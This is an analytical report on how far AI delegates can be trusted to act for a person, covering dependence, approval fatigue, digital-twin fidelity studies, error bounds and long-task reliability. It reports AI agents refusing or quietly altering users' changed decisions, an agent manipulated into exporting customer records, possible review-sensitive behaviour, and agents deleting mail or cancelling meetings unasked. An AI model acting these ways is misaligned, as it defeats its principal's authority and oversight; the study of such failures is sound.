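Critch and Krueger use the term *human enfeeblement* for people becoming physically or mentally weaker because of help or interference from AI systems. They say it could be a side effect of even successful delegation, if many people come to depend on systems that each serve one person. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each act of delegation can seem sensible on its own while the person gradually loses the ability to recognise when the AI is wrong.

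The ask-or-act rule could make this worse, because under it the delegate stops asking once the principal's answers are no more reliable than its own. Suppose the delegate is right about 95% of $20,000 contracts and a question costs $2. If the principal is right about 98% of them, asking reduces the expected loss by $600, so the delegate should ask. If years of delegation lower her accuracy to 90%, then under the rule the delegate should act alone, and past delegation would have created the justification for more.

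The best evidence for a loss of skill comes from three randomized trials by Liu and colleagues, described in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension with an AI assistant, which the researchers then took away without warning. In the fractions task, these participants solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had an assistant. They also gave up more often. Because the trials were randomized, the assistant probably caused the difference. But they don't show that the loss lasts, and solving fractions is very different from deciding whether to keep a client.

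*Always Want to Use it for Everything*, a 2026 study of how young adults perceive dependence on AI, is closer to the subject. Participants described handing over decisions and emotional work to chatbots, and some felt their abilities had faded. This is weaker evidence, because people may misjudge how their abilities have changed.

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks people could lose the ability to care about things, as well as knowledge. He treats caring as a set of skills that need practice, including noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing to it despite uncertainty, and making and keeping promises to others. Someone who writes her own reply to a difficult client may discover that she no longer wants the client, which she might never find out if a delegate wrote it. Rousse presents no measurements, but he usefully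 proposes judging a system by whether it takes away people's opportunities to practise these skills or helps them continue.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats delegating a task as harmless when the delegate is reliable and the person seldom needs the skill involved. Few people would regret forgetting how to rebook a flight. But as long as a principal uses a delegate, she needs to be able to judge its work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the important question is whether people could take a task back in practice, whatever their formal rights. It recommends that organizations keep human expertise and test their plans for switching. A principal could do the same by handling her own inbox for one week every three months.

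She loses almost no practice by delegating during a two-week vacation, but a healthy person who delegates for ten years could lose a great deal. The argument is weaker for someone already in decline, because she may lose the skill with or without a delegate. If her family refuses her one to keep her in practice, she may miss bills, let her insurance lapse and have to give up living alone sooner. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent that helps a blind person navigate busy staircases, and few people would tell that person to manage without it to keep in practice. Rousse's test still suggests how to divide the work for someone in decline. The delegate could pay her bills and let her decide who visits on Sunday for as long as she can. None of these studies tested people with dementia, so they can't show whether the practice would slow her decline.

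### What people say they would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about delegating tasks to AI agents for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. The survey ran from April to July 2026 and covered 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task per area, for 2,601 ratings in all. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

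People chose "the entire amount" in 15.0% of ratings and "none" in 16.0%. The average rating was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 31.8% of answers were "none". People were more evenly divided on personal finance (2.07), with 17.0% wanting to hand over the whole task and 18.7% none of it.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked how much the person and the AI would need to collaborate on a task, and how much the AI should lead if they worked together. People who wanted the AI to lead also tended to want it to do more of the task. But after adjusting for other factors, the researchers found no clear link between how much collaboration people thought a task needed and how much of it they would hand over. Some people evidently want software to do most of the work while they stay involved.

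The survey had no rating for who should have the final say, so Wheeler and colleagues drew their conclusions about authority from an open question on how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% included a request for help or collaboration, 48.0% included a request for the AI to carry out the task, and 25.6% included both. One person wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

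Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer *bounded autonomy*, in which the AI does much of the work and people keep authority over important decisions. The appointment example fits this well, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved approval, a choice or a veto, which is weak evidence that people generally want to keep that authority. The true share may be higher, because nobody asked about it directly and people who wanted no AI involvement never saw the question.

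The ratings also give the fourth view only partial support. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. One extra point of worry on a five-point scale lowered the amount they wanted by about 0.08 points, while one extra point of trust in the AI raised it by 0.47. How much a task affected their identity or the people they cared about made no clear difference after adjustment for factors including trust and area of life. That adjustment could have hidden an effect, because high stakes may make people trust an AI less to begin with.

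The tasks were also less consequential than the decisions this view would leave to people. The communication tasks covered drafting messages, translation, summaries, appointments and customer service, but not apologies or condolences. The finance tasks included budgets and subscriptions, but not the sale of a house. The respondents judged hypothetical scenarios instead of using working agents, most already knew AI well, and about 90% were under 55. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of what people would want as their own minds declined.

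### Approving without reading

To leave a decision to a person, designers usually have the delegate prepare everything and wait for approval. Critics reply that this protects nobody if the person approves without reading. Suppose a delegate sends its principal 30 requests a day and is right 99% of the time. She will see a wrong request about once every three days, among roughly 100 correct ones. If she reads only one request in five, chosen at random, she will catch at most a fifth of the errors on average. Careful reading feels even more pointless when the delegate is more accurate, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is usually right.

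Careless approval also undermines the other arguments. If the principal hasn't read the refusal to her brother, she can't explain it, even though the log records her approval. A condolence note she approves carelessly isn't much more hers than one the delegate sent alone, and pressing a button gives her no practice in deciding.

People who hold this view can respond by having the delegate ask for approval much less often and making the remaining decisions harder to approve without thinking. The delegate could reschedule meetings on its own. Before a house sale, it could present the offers without recommending one, then ask the principal to choose and write a sentence explaining why. That would be absurd for a meeting but is a small burden for a house sale. If the sentence shows that she hasn't understood what she is selling, the delegate should stop and contact her surrogate, even if she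 has already pressed "approve".

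## How well personal data predict what one person would decide

The four views disagree partly about a factual question, how often a delegate would decide as its principal would have decided. This is the delegate's *fidelity*, and how much anyone can sensibly hand over without review depends on it. Gwern expects a delegate with enough of a person's data to match her decisions closely enough that she can stop checking most of its work. Researchers have mostly measured fidelity with questionnaires. They collect information about a person, ask a language model to answer new questions as that person, and compare its answers with the person's own.

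### What a fidelity score means

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of questions that the model answers as the person did. Agreement is hard to interpret alone because people don't always repeat their own answers, so researchers often ask the same questions again after two weeks. If a person repeats 80% of her answers and the model matches 68% of her answers, the model's *normalized* score is 68/80, or 85%. A reader who mistakes this score for agreement will think the model was wrong on 15% of the questions, when it was wrong on 32%.

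A model can match a person's decisions more often than she repeats them on a retest, although her consistency is sometimes treated as a ceiling on the model's accuracy. Suppose she accepts a certain kind of invitation 80% of the time, with no pattern to the refusals. Any two of her decisions match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while a delegate that always accepts matches her 80% of the time.

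Agreement also depends on how much people have in common. For example, a principal might receive 100 client requests, each of which most people in her position would accept. She would accept 80 and refuse 20. Software that accepts everything agrees with her 80% of the time without any information about her. A delegate with 85% agreement might accept the same 80 and correctly refuse only five of the other 20, missing three-quarters of the refusals that distinguish her from most people. Another delegate with a much better model of her could also reach 85%, by correctly refusing 15 requests and wrongly refusing 10 that she would have accepted.

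A useful study reports how much personal data improve the accuracy of predictions over a guess that uses no personal information, or only demographic facts such as age, sex and income. If the improvement is small, the delegate may still work well, but not because of the personal data.

### Two hours of interview

In the best-known experiment, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer asked each of them about their life story and their views on society for about two hours. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, which covers politics, religion, family and work, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. The researchers gave a language model each person's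 interview transcript and told it to imitate that person.

The 2024 version became known for a score of 85% on the survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this figure is normalized, and that a model with only demographic facts reached about 70% on the same scale. Park and colleagues have since run the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and they now report plain agreement:

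| Basis for the prediction | Agreement with the person's survey answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With both kinds of data, the model reached 92% of people's own consistency, but guessing the most common answer already reached 75%. The personal data closed about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency (13.5 of 20.2 points).

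Interview and survey answers substantially improved the model's predictions by moving them away from generic answers and toward those of the particular person. Park and colleagues checked this with 200 participants by also running the model with no information about anyone. With only demographic facts, the model matched these generic answers on 75% of questions and the real person's answers on 61%. With the interview and survey answers, it matched the generic answers on 64% and the person's on 73%.

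A delegate that matched its principal's decisions 72.8% of the time would still be too inaccurate for much unsupervised work. If each question cost her $2, the ask-or-act rule would let it act alone only where a mistake cost less than about $7. Most decisions in an inbox are probably easier to predict than someone's opinion of the courts, so a delegate might do much better with email, though a survey can't show how much.

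### Twins that resemble the average person

A second group of researchers built *digital twins*, language models set up to answer as particular people, from questionnaires alone. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to 500 questions from 2,058 Americans, who spent about two and a half hours each. The researchers held back the answers to classic experiments on judgment and to a set of buying decisions, and had the twins predict them. The twins scored 71.7%, which is 88% of the 81.7% that people's own answers scored on a retest. Random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% of the retest score.

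Many of the same people later took part in a much harder test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 164 preregistered outcomes, from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. Their accuracy score measures how close a twin's answer is to its person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.833.

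Twins given everything a person had told the researchers had an average accuracy of 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that could be due to chance. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. So nearly all of the accuracy came from what the model had learned about people in general.

Peng and colleagues also tested how well the twins captured differences between people. For each outcome, they calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people, where 1 means a perfect match in the pattern of differences and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.20 with full data, 0.15 with demographic facts and 0.08 with no personal information. The extra data clearly helped on this measure, though all three averages were low.

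Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Digital twins given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both. With full data they might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but the difference between the two people is now correct. That could be enough for someone who wants to know which of two customers is more anxious. A principal needs her delegate to get her own answer right, although if its answers are always one point too high, a few corrections from her should fix the error.

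Corrections help less when the individual information is missing altogether. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out that shuffling simulated answers among the people they represent leaves the average unchanged. They rebuilt 12 behavioural studies with Toubia and colleagues' twins and found that the twins could reproduce average effects but were little help in identifying which individuals differed from the average. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether twins could reduce the number of people researchers need to survey, not whether they could act for one person. But a delegate that reproduces averages would serve an unusual principal badly, even if it scored well across all users.

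In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) offer an explanation for this. They gave two small commercial models profiles of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries, and had the models answer 15 attitude questions for each respondent. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for people with that profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. People's answers vary a great deal around what their profiles suggest, while the models mostly gave the typical answer, and gave it more consistently than people do.

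No method could have predicted individuals' answers very well from these profiles. Even the typical answer, estimated from the human data, correlated at just 0.44 with them. A more worrying result for a delegate is that a model's answers varied little when it was asked again, with about 12% of the variation that the profile left unexplained among real people. A principal might take a model's consistent answers as a sign that it understands her, when they would be just as consistent for anyone with her profile. Comparing several versions of a delegate, as Gwern plans, wouldn't reveal the problem if they all gave the typical answer.

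It isn't clear why Park and colleagues recently got much better results than Peng and colleagues, but a closer match between interviews and questions is a likelier explanation than a newer model. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped closely with the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The 19 studies, by contrast, used many new situations on which a personality test has little bearing. A newer model may also have helped, but Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and never got the correlation above 0.232. Wang and colleagues likewise found that newer models improved some results without reliably making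 the twins useful substitutes for human answers.

If this is right, a delegate will predict some kinds of decisions much better than others, even for the same person. Years of email about meetings could make it very good at predicting what that person would decide about meetings, but leave it deciding everything else much as the average person would.

### Which data help, and when more stops helping

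Interviews and surveys helped about equally in Park and colleagues' experiment. Interviews predicted answers about background, work, religion and well-being better, while surveys predicted attitudes better. Adding one to the other raised agreement by about three points.

More of the same kind of data helped much less. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, agreement fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a fifth of the transcript was enough for about three-quarters of the gain over demographic facts. But the deletions were spread over the whole conversation. The first 24 minutes alone might have done worse, because they would have left out whole topics. A bullet-point summary of the interview reached 68.7%, so the model relied much more on what people said than on how they said it. Peng and colleagues likewise found that a 13,000-character summary worked about as well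 as the full set of questions and answers, which ran to about 128,000 characters.

These results are consistent with Gwern's view that a fairly small amount of information could describe a person's values. They are also consistent with a less hopeful explanation, that current models can use only a small part of the information they receive. In both experiments, the returns from additional data diminished well before the model matched people's own consistency.

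Training on other people's data can also improve predictions about one person. Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions it would have to predict. For people left out of the training, this raised agreement from 69.0% to 75.2%. With only demographic facts to learn from, the model reached 62.2%. A provider with many customers could do the same for common decisions if customers let it pool their data, but this would help less with decisions that few of them have faced.

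Delegates are more likely to start from messages and purchases than from a two-hour interview, but the evidence that such data predict a person's answers is weaker. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire from text they had written. Average error was often low, but in many cases only because the models predicted scores close to typical ones. GPT-4 predicted individuals most convincingly, but only on some traits.

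*APeB* (2026), a benchmark built on shopping histories, found that models did better with a shopper's own history than with somebody else's, so the history contained usable information about that person. Simply adding more of it had limited benefit. Telling a wanted product from a random one is easy, because the search query mostly indicates which is wanted. Current models had trouble picking the product the person bought when the alternatives came from the same shopping trip. A delegate often faces this harder choice, because a principal who asks for a hotel near the station would usually consider several.

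Gwern has written far more than most people, yet he reports that current chatbots imitate him badly. He thinks GPT-3 captured him better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro does now, although the newer model was trained on much more of his work. He blames the training that turns a language model into an assistant, and adds that companies have begun to block imitation of named writers. This is one author's judgment about style and ideas, and a model that writes nothing like him might still predict which invitations he would decline. But it suggests that a large archive isn't enough with today's commercial models.

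### Rare and serious choices

A high average can also hide failures on the decisions that matter most. One of Toubia and colleagues' questions described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, both the first time and on the retest, but only 4% of their twins did. So at least 41% of the twins chose differently from the person they represented, even though each twin had that person's answers to hundreds of other questions.

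The scenario was hypothetical, but many people evidently object to taking a lethal risk deliberately. A delegate is supposed to follow its principal, even when refusing looks like a mistake based on the two death rates alone. Toubia and colleagues suspect that the twins trust doctors more than people do, or that models have difficulty representing views on polarized subjects such as vaccination. In another experiment, the twins all chose the safer of two gambles, while people were divided. Because the twins err in the same direction within each experiment, averaging over many twins, or asking one twin many times, would not remove the errors.

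Records of daily life do little to prevent this, because most days are alike, as Gwern observes, and an inbox may contain no decisions about surgery, a care home or the sale of a house. The delegate then has to rely on its underlying model's default judgment. Its overall score could still be excellent, because such decisions are a tiny fraction of the total.

### What people say and what they do

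Interviews and surveys record what people say about themselves, which is more useful for predicting what else they will say than what they will do. In Park and colleagues' games, participants decided how much money to share or to risk on a stranger's cooperation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers added. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The model leaned towards whatever earned the most money, and the two-hour interviews did not correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

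A delegate could instead learn from a person's choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) tested two AI agents for each participant, one based on the participant's past choices and one on stated preferences. For about three-quarters of participants, the agent based on choices matched their decisions at least as well as the other did.

Participants then chose which agent should decide for them. Excluding those for whom the two were equally accurate, 56% chose the better one, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Although 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, they were often wrong about which agent was better. So a principal's feeling that a delegate understands her is poor evidence that it will decide as she would, and a vendor's satisfaction survey would have the same weakness.

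Benthall and Shekman object to learning from a person's choices because people often act against their own interests. A delegate that closely imitates a person's behaviour can therefore depart from her wishes, and no amount of data can determine which it should follow.

### When the principal changes her mind

A two-week retest measures only how steady people are over two weeks, but a delegate that uses a ten-year archive has a principal who has changed jobs, friends and opinions since the archive began. Older messages add data but make it less representative of her now. A developer can give recent messages more weight, but then the delegate has less to learn from.

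The delegate might also treat her new decision as the error. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) examines assistants that let their understanding of a user override the user's current request. The study began with 118 public reports from users. In one, a person asked for one more image prompt and called it the last attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, described the request as procrastination and declined to help. Such reports show that the problem occurs, but not how often.

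Yang then tested six models in a controlled conversation. A simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing the removal of a senior employee, then reversed direction and asked for a message. In two versions, the executive had mostly defended the removal and now wanted to offer the employee the job back. In the third, the executive had come to regret the removal and now wanted to close the door on a return. Five of the models also received these requests with no earlier conversation, and they wrote all 130 messages. After the conversation, the six models delivered 197 of 270. GPT-5.5 delivered all 45 of its messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 delivered only four, usually because it first asked the executive to explain or reconsider. Of the delivered messages, 36% contained changes nobody had requested, most of them apologetic or conciliatory wording.

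A second scenario produced more serious changes. A founder who had been planning to take a company public decided during the conversation to keep it private, and asked the model for an email telling the board. Only nine of 90 responses provided an email that properly told the board of the decision. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that announced a pause or delay instead, which left the original plan in place.

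To test whether people would notice such a substitution, Yang ran an experiment with 360 participants and scripted assistant replies. Each participant first worked with an assistant on a letter supporting a startup, then withdrew from the investment and asked for a letter cancelling it. When the assistant complied, 53 of 60 people sent the cancellation. In another group of 60, the assistant, without saying so, gave them a letter that only suspended the investment. Forty-five people sent it, and 11 of them later said they had wanted to cancel. People in this group were no more likely than those in the first to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision.

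When the assistant objected openly, fewer people sent a letter (47% to 60%, depending on how it objected), but every letter they sent was a cancellation. An open objection may annoy people but still be much safer than a quiet change. Approval alone is a weak safeguard here, since participants could read the whole letter before sending it.

Even among participants whose assistant complied, 43% said at the end that they preferred suspension. The money was imaginary and the decision to withdraw was scripted, so many may never have felt strongly about it, which limits what one can conclude from their stated wishes. Yang also studied history only within a single conversation, not memory that lasts across months. The users in his model tests didn't explain why they had changed their minds, though a real principal often would.

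Still, the results show a weakness in using past decisions to measure fidelity. Suppose a principal has always renewed a supplier's contract and now tells her delegate to end it. The better the delegate predicts her decisions from the archive, the less likely this instruction will seem. A test based on the archive would give the delegate a higher score for predicting a renewal. The delegate's designers have to decide separately that a clear new instruction overrides the prediction, as Tallinn and Ngo's principle of deference requires when she tells the delegate not to do something.

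People do sometimes want an earlier decision to override a later one. In one of the reports Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant not to write complete code. When he later asked for a complete piece, it refused, and he was delighted. He had given the assistant a rule for that situation, and a delegate that has only found a pattern in someone's old messages doesn't have the same permission to refuse.

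### A test on real decisions

A better test would follow a principal for several months while she answered her own messages as usual. Before she opened each one, the delegate would record what it would do and how confident it was, so that it couldn't learn her answer first. She wouldn't see the prediction until she had decided, so that she couldn't copy it. Two other versions of the delegate, one with no personal data and one with another person's archive, would predict the same decisions, to show how much her own data contributed. She would also decide some cases again a few weeks later, to measure her consistency.

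The score should reflect what each mistake would cost. Out of 1,000 decisions, one delegate might disagree with her on 30 and another on 50, for agreement rates of 97% and 95%. If the first delegate was wrong about two $20,000 contracts and 28 meetings worth $20 each, its mistakes would cost $40,560. If the second was wrong only about $20 meetings, its mistakes would cost $1,000. The delegate's recorded confidence also matters. If the first delegate had been unsure enough to ask about both contracts, at $2 a question, its total would have been $564.

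None of the experiments above does all of this. *APeB* comes closest to everyday decisions because it uses shopping records, but those choices had already been made, and buying the wrong product seldom does serious harm. A prospective study would need many principals, since one person may face only a handful of serious decisions in a year. It should also run long enough to include some genuine changes of mind, and report separately how the delegate handled them. Good results across a thousand people would justify less supervision for the kinds of decision tested, though a principal who often differs from others would still want to see her own results.

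Someone with an early diagnosis of dementia would have to take the test while her own decisions could still be the standard for judging the delegate's predictions. She could repeat it every few months, with a larger share of hard questions about care, money and family than she would find in her inbox. Many of those questions would have to be hypothetical, but the vaccine example shows that hypothetical questions can reveal a large error before it does any harm.

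## What a clean record under supervision shows about acting alone

Few principals will run a test like that. Most will check their delegate's replies for a few weeks, find nothing badly wrong, and stop checking. Whether this is reasonable depends on how many replies they checked, how much harm a mistake could do, and whether the delegate's work stays the same after they stop.

### What 300 clean replies can prove

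Suppose a principal reviews 300 of her delegate's replies before a vacation and finds no serious errors. If the delegate makes serious errors at a rate *e*, the chance of 300 clean replies is (1 − *e*)^300, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 1%. Statisticians call this 1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate, because a delegate with a higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. For *n* clean replies, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

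An error rate of 1% sounds low, but the delegate may send 200 replies while she is away. At that rate, the chance of at least one serious error among them is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

To be equally confident that the expected number of serious errors over the vacation is at most 0.1, she needs a bound of 0.1/200, or 0.05%. That takes about 6,000 clean reviews, or 300 days at 20 reviews a day.

The bound is pessimistic by design, since a perfect delegate would also produce a clean record. If the principal instead began by considering every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after 300 clean reviews she would put the chance of at least one serious error in the next 200 replies at 200/501, or about 40%. Good evidence about similar delegates could justify a lower figure, but 300 clean reviews alone can't give much reassurance about a run of replies two-thirds as long as the record.

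How much this doubt matters depends on what a mistake costs. If the principal uses the upper bound as the chance of error, the ask-or-act rule lets the delegate act alone when the loss from a mistake, *L*, and the cost of a question, *c*, satisfy

(3/*n*)*L* < *c*, or equivalently *L* < *cn*/3.

With a question costing $2, the track record supports the following:

| Clean reviews | Upper bound on the error rate | Largest loss per mistake at which the delegate may act alone |
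|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $20 |
| 300 | 1% | $200 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | $4,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $20,000 |

About 30 clean reviews are therefore enough to let the delegate move meetings, where a mistake costs $20. It would need 30,000 clean reviews to handle $20,000 contracts, which is more contracts than any individual signs in a lifetime.

A provider could reach 30,000 contracts by pooling ten similar ones from each of 3,000 customers, but the pooled error rate would be an average across customers. If a delegate always misjudged one customer in a hundred and was right about everyone else, its pooled error rate would be 1%, but it would be useless to the customers it misjudged. Pooled records are better evidence about errors that don't depend on the customer, such as sending a contract to the wrong address, than about whether a particular customer would have accepted the contract's terms.

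### Three ways the bound can be wrong

The calculation assumes that the delegate's future messages will be of the same kinds as those the principal reviewed. If only six of the 300 replies concerned contracts, the upper bound for contract replies is 39%. She should count clean reviews separately for each kind of decision.

It also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the 300 replies belong to 30 conversations of ten replies each, and the delegate either understands a conversation or gets all of it wrong. She then has only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10% of conversations. At that rate, there would be an 88% chance that the delegate gets at least one of the vacation's 20 conversations wrong, about the same as before. But that conversation would contain ten bad replies, and the recipient would have relied on each one before getting the next.

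Finally, the principal has to notice errors when she sees them. If she notices only half, the bound doubles to 2%, and the chance of a serious error during the vacation rises to 98%. She can measure how many she notices by having someone slip a few deliberately wrong drafts among the real ones. If she catches eight out of ten, her 300 clean reviews count as about 240.

As someone in the early stages of dementia becomes less able to notice her delegate's mistakes, she will correct fewer of them, and the delegate's record will improve. The record won't show why. A second person who reads some of the same replies could tell whether the delegate is making fewer mistakes or she is missing more of them.

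### Longer tasks

A delegate that has answered single emails well may next be asked to organize a conference. If it is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task. A delegate that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would complete three-hour tasks about 80% of the time. It would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes or less. A claim that a system "can do" ten hours of work is therefore weak evidence that anyone should leave it alone for ten hours.

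*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on long tasks. The researchers, at Microsoft Research, had 19 language models edit real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, subtitles and computer code. Each edit was paired with a second edit that reversed it. In one case, a model split a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers could measure the damage by comparing the two versions. Their comparison ignored harmless changes, such as writing 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms, but penalized a change from 200 grams to 800. Each document went through ten of these round trips, or 20 steps, and nobody corrected errors along the way.

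The three strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had damaged only 3% to 6% of the content after the first two steps, but an average of 25% by the end. A short trial could also be a poor guide to which model to choose. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two steps (91.5 and 91.1 out of 100), but after twenty they scored 48.3 and 64.1.

Most of the damage came from a few large errors. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a document lost at least ten points in a single round trip, and these failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26.6% of runs had a critical failure in the first ten steps, and 38.1% had one by the twentieth. Of the runs with no critical failure in the first ten steps, about 16% had one in the last ten (11.5 out of 73.4).

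This is close to a direct test of what a clean record is worth. Ten clean steps reduced the risk over the next ten from about 27% to 16%, a real improvement but still far from safe. Some of the reduction probably came from the documents, because those that were easy to edit were more likely to get through the first ten steps cleanly. The later steps also often repeated earlier edits. A principal who saw ten clean steps would therefore have learned something about how the model handles that document, but less about how it would handle another.

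Results varied widely between kinds of work. Of the 19 models, 17 edited Python code without loss, but the best model reached a score of 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents, ending with a score of 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9 on documents ten times as long. The strongest models' errors were also hard to spot. These models mostly changed content, whereas weaker ones deleted it, and someone skimming a budget is more likely to miss a wrong figure than a missing page.

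These numbers probably overstate the risk for a current delegate. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can check work between steps. Giving the models basic tools for running code and handling files made the results slightly worse, but Microsoft says this simple setup doesn't represent products built for a particular job. The newest models tested date from March 2026. OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in the preceding 16 months, and later ones may well do better still. Managing an inbox also rarely involves 20 major reorganizations of the same file. The pattern of long clean stretches broken by large errors is more worrying for a principal than the 25%, because a short period of supervision can easily fall within a clean stretch.

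### Messages from strangers

A delegate's record on ordinary mail shows how often it fails on ordinary mail. Someone who wants to mislead it will search for an unusual message that works, and can then send that message again, to this delegate and to others built on the same model. An error rate of one in 10,000 is excellent if errors occur at random, but it offers little protection against a person searching for a message that causes one.

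Such a message may not look suspicious to a reviewer. In one incident in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI failures, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. The firm didn't require approval for exports, and the system logged this one only after the data had left.

Testing the delegate before it goes into service, with people who try hard to mislead it, gives better evidence. If they fail, how reassuring that is depends on how skilled they are. For mail from unknown senders, limiting what the delegate can access is safer than relying on its record, because even a persuasive request can't get it to export the customer list if it has no way to do so.

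### Conduct without a reviewer

Supervision can change the delegate's results even if the delegate hasn't detected it. When the principal corrects a draft before it goes out, the delegate never has to act in the situation its mistake would have created. Ross and Bagnell found that errors can compound in such situations. A record of corrected drafts therefore makes the delegate look safer than it would be alone.

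A delegate may also have clues about whether anyone will check its work, such as drafts waiting for approval or a test inbox full of invented names. If training rewarded it for pleasing reviewers, it could have learned to be careful mainly when a review is likely, much as Tallinn and Ngo's robotic claw learned to look successful on camera. No number of approved drafts could rule this out, because the delegate wrote all of them under review, when it would be careful anyway.

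A provider could test whether a delegate makes more serious errors when it acts alone. It would randomly assign each message to be sent without review or held for approval, then have people judge both sets without knowing which was which. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 1% to 3%, it would need about 770 messages in each set. That is a lot for one principal, but a provider with thousands of willing customers could collect them in a day. People would still have to correct any mistakes in the messages the delegate sent alone.

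### Promising trials and what followed

Electric Elves, the office assistants at the University of Southern California, are known for handing decisions over carefully, but their first method was cruder. Each user had an agent called Friday, which learned from the user's choices as the earlier Calendar Apprentice had. When a decision came up, Friday asked the user what to do and whether it should make similar decisions alone in future. It learned a separate set of rules from the answers to each question.

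*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) reports that early tests of Friday, a software assistant, were promising. But when Friday asked a question and the user didn't answer, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in a meeting room wondering whether he was coming. So the developers let it act alone after five minutes of silence, and put it into use around the clock. One user's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division's director and volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, in both cases because it had generalized from too few examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

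The developers replaced the learned rules with a planner that assigned explicit penalties to wrong decisions, delays and interruptions, and planned several steps ahead. Ten people used this version heavily between June and December 2000. It monitored nearly 700 meetings and, for most users, made at least half of the postponements without being told to. Scerri and colleagues say it never repeated the serious mistakes, and that its remaining errors were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early.

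If the meetings were independent, a record of 700 without such a mistake puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.4% per meeting. The record is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because the developers were among the users and judged their own system. Some users also adapted to Friday, arriving a minute or two early in case it treated them as late and moved the meeting. The better evidence is that the developers could explain why the mistakes stopped. The planner penalized wrongful cancellations so heavily that it would ask before cancelling, and it favored one long postponement over many short ones. Unlike a count of past meetings alone, such an explanation can also apply to future meetings.

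Before the safety researcher's OpenClaw agent deleted her emails in February 2026, it had worked in a test inbox for weeks. Goldman reports that it lost her instruction to ask first after she connected it to her real inbox. The software may have dropped the instruction while condensing the model's context window, as in the similar case Gwern mentions. If her test inbox held much less mail, the software may never have needed to condense anything there, so the weeks of good results would not have tested for this failure.

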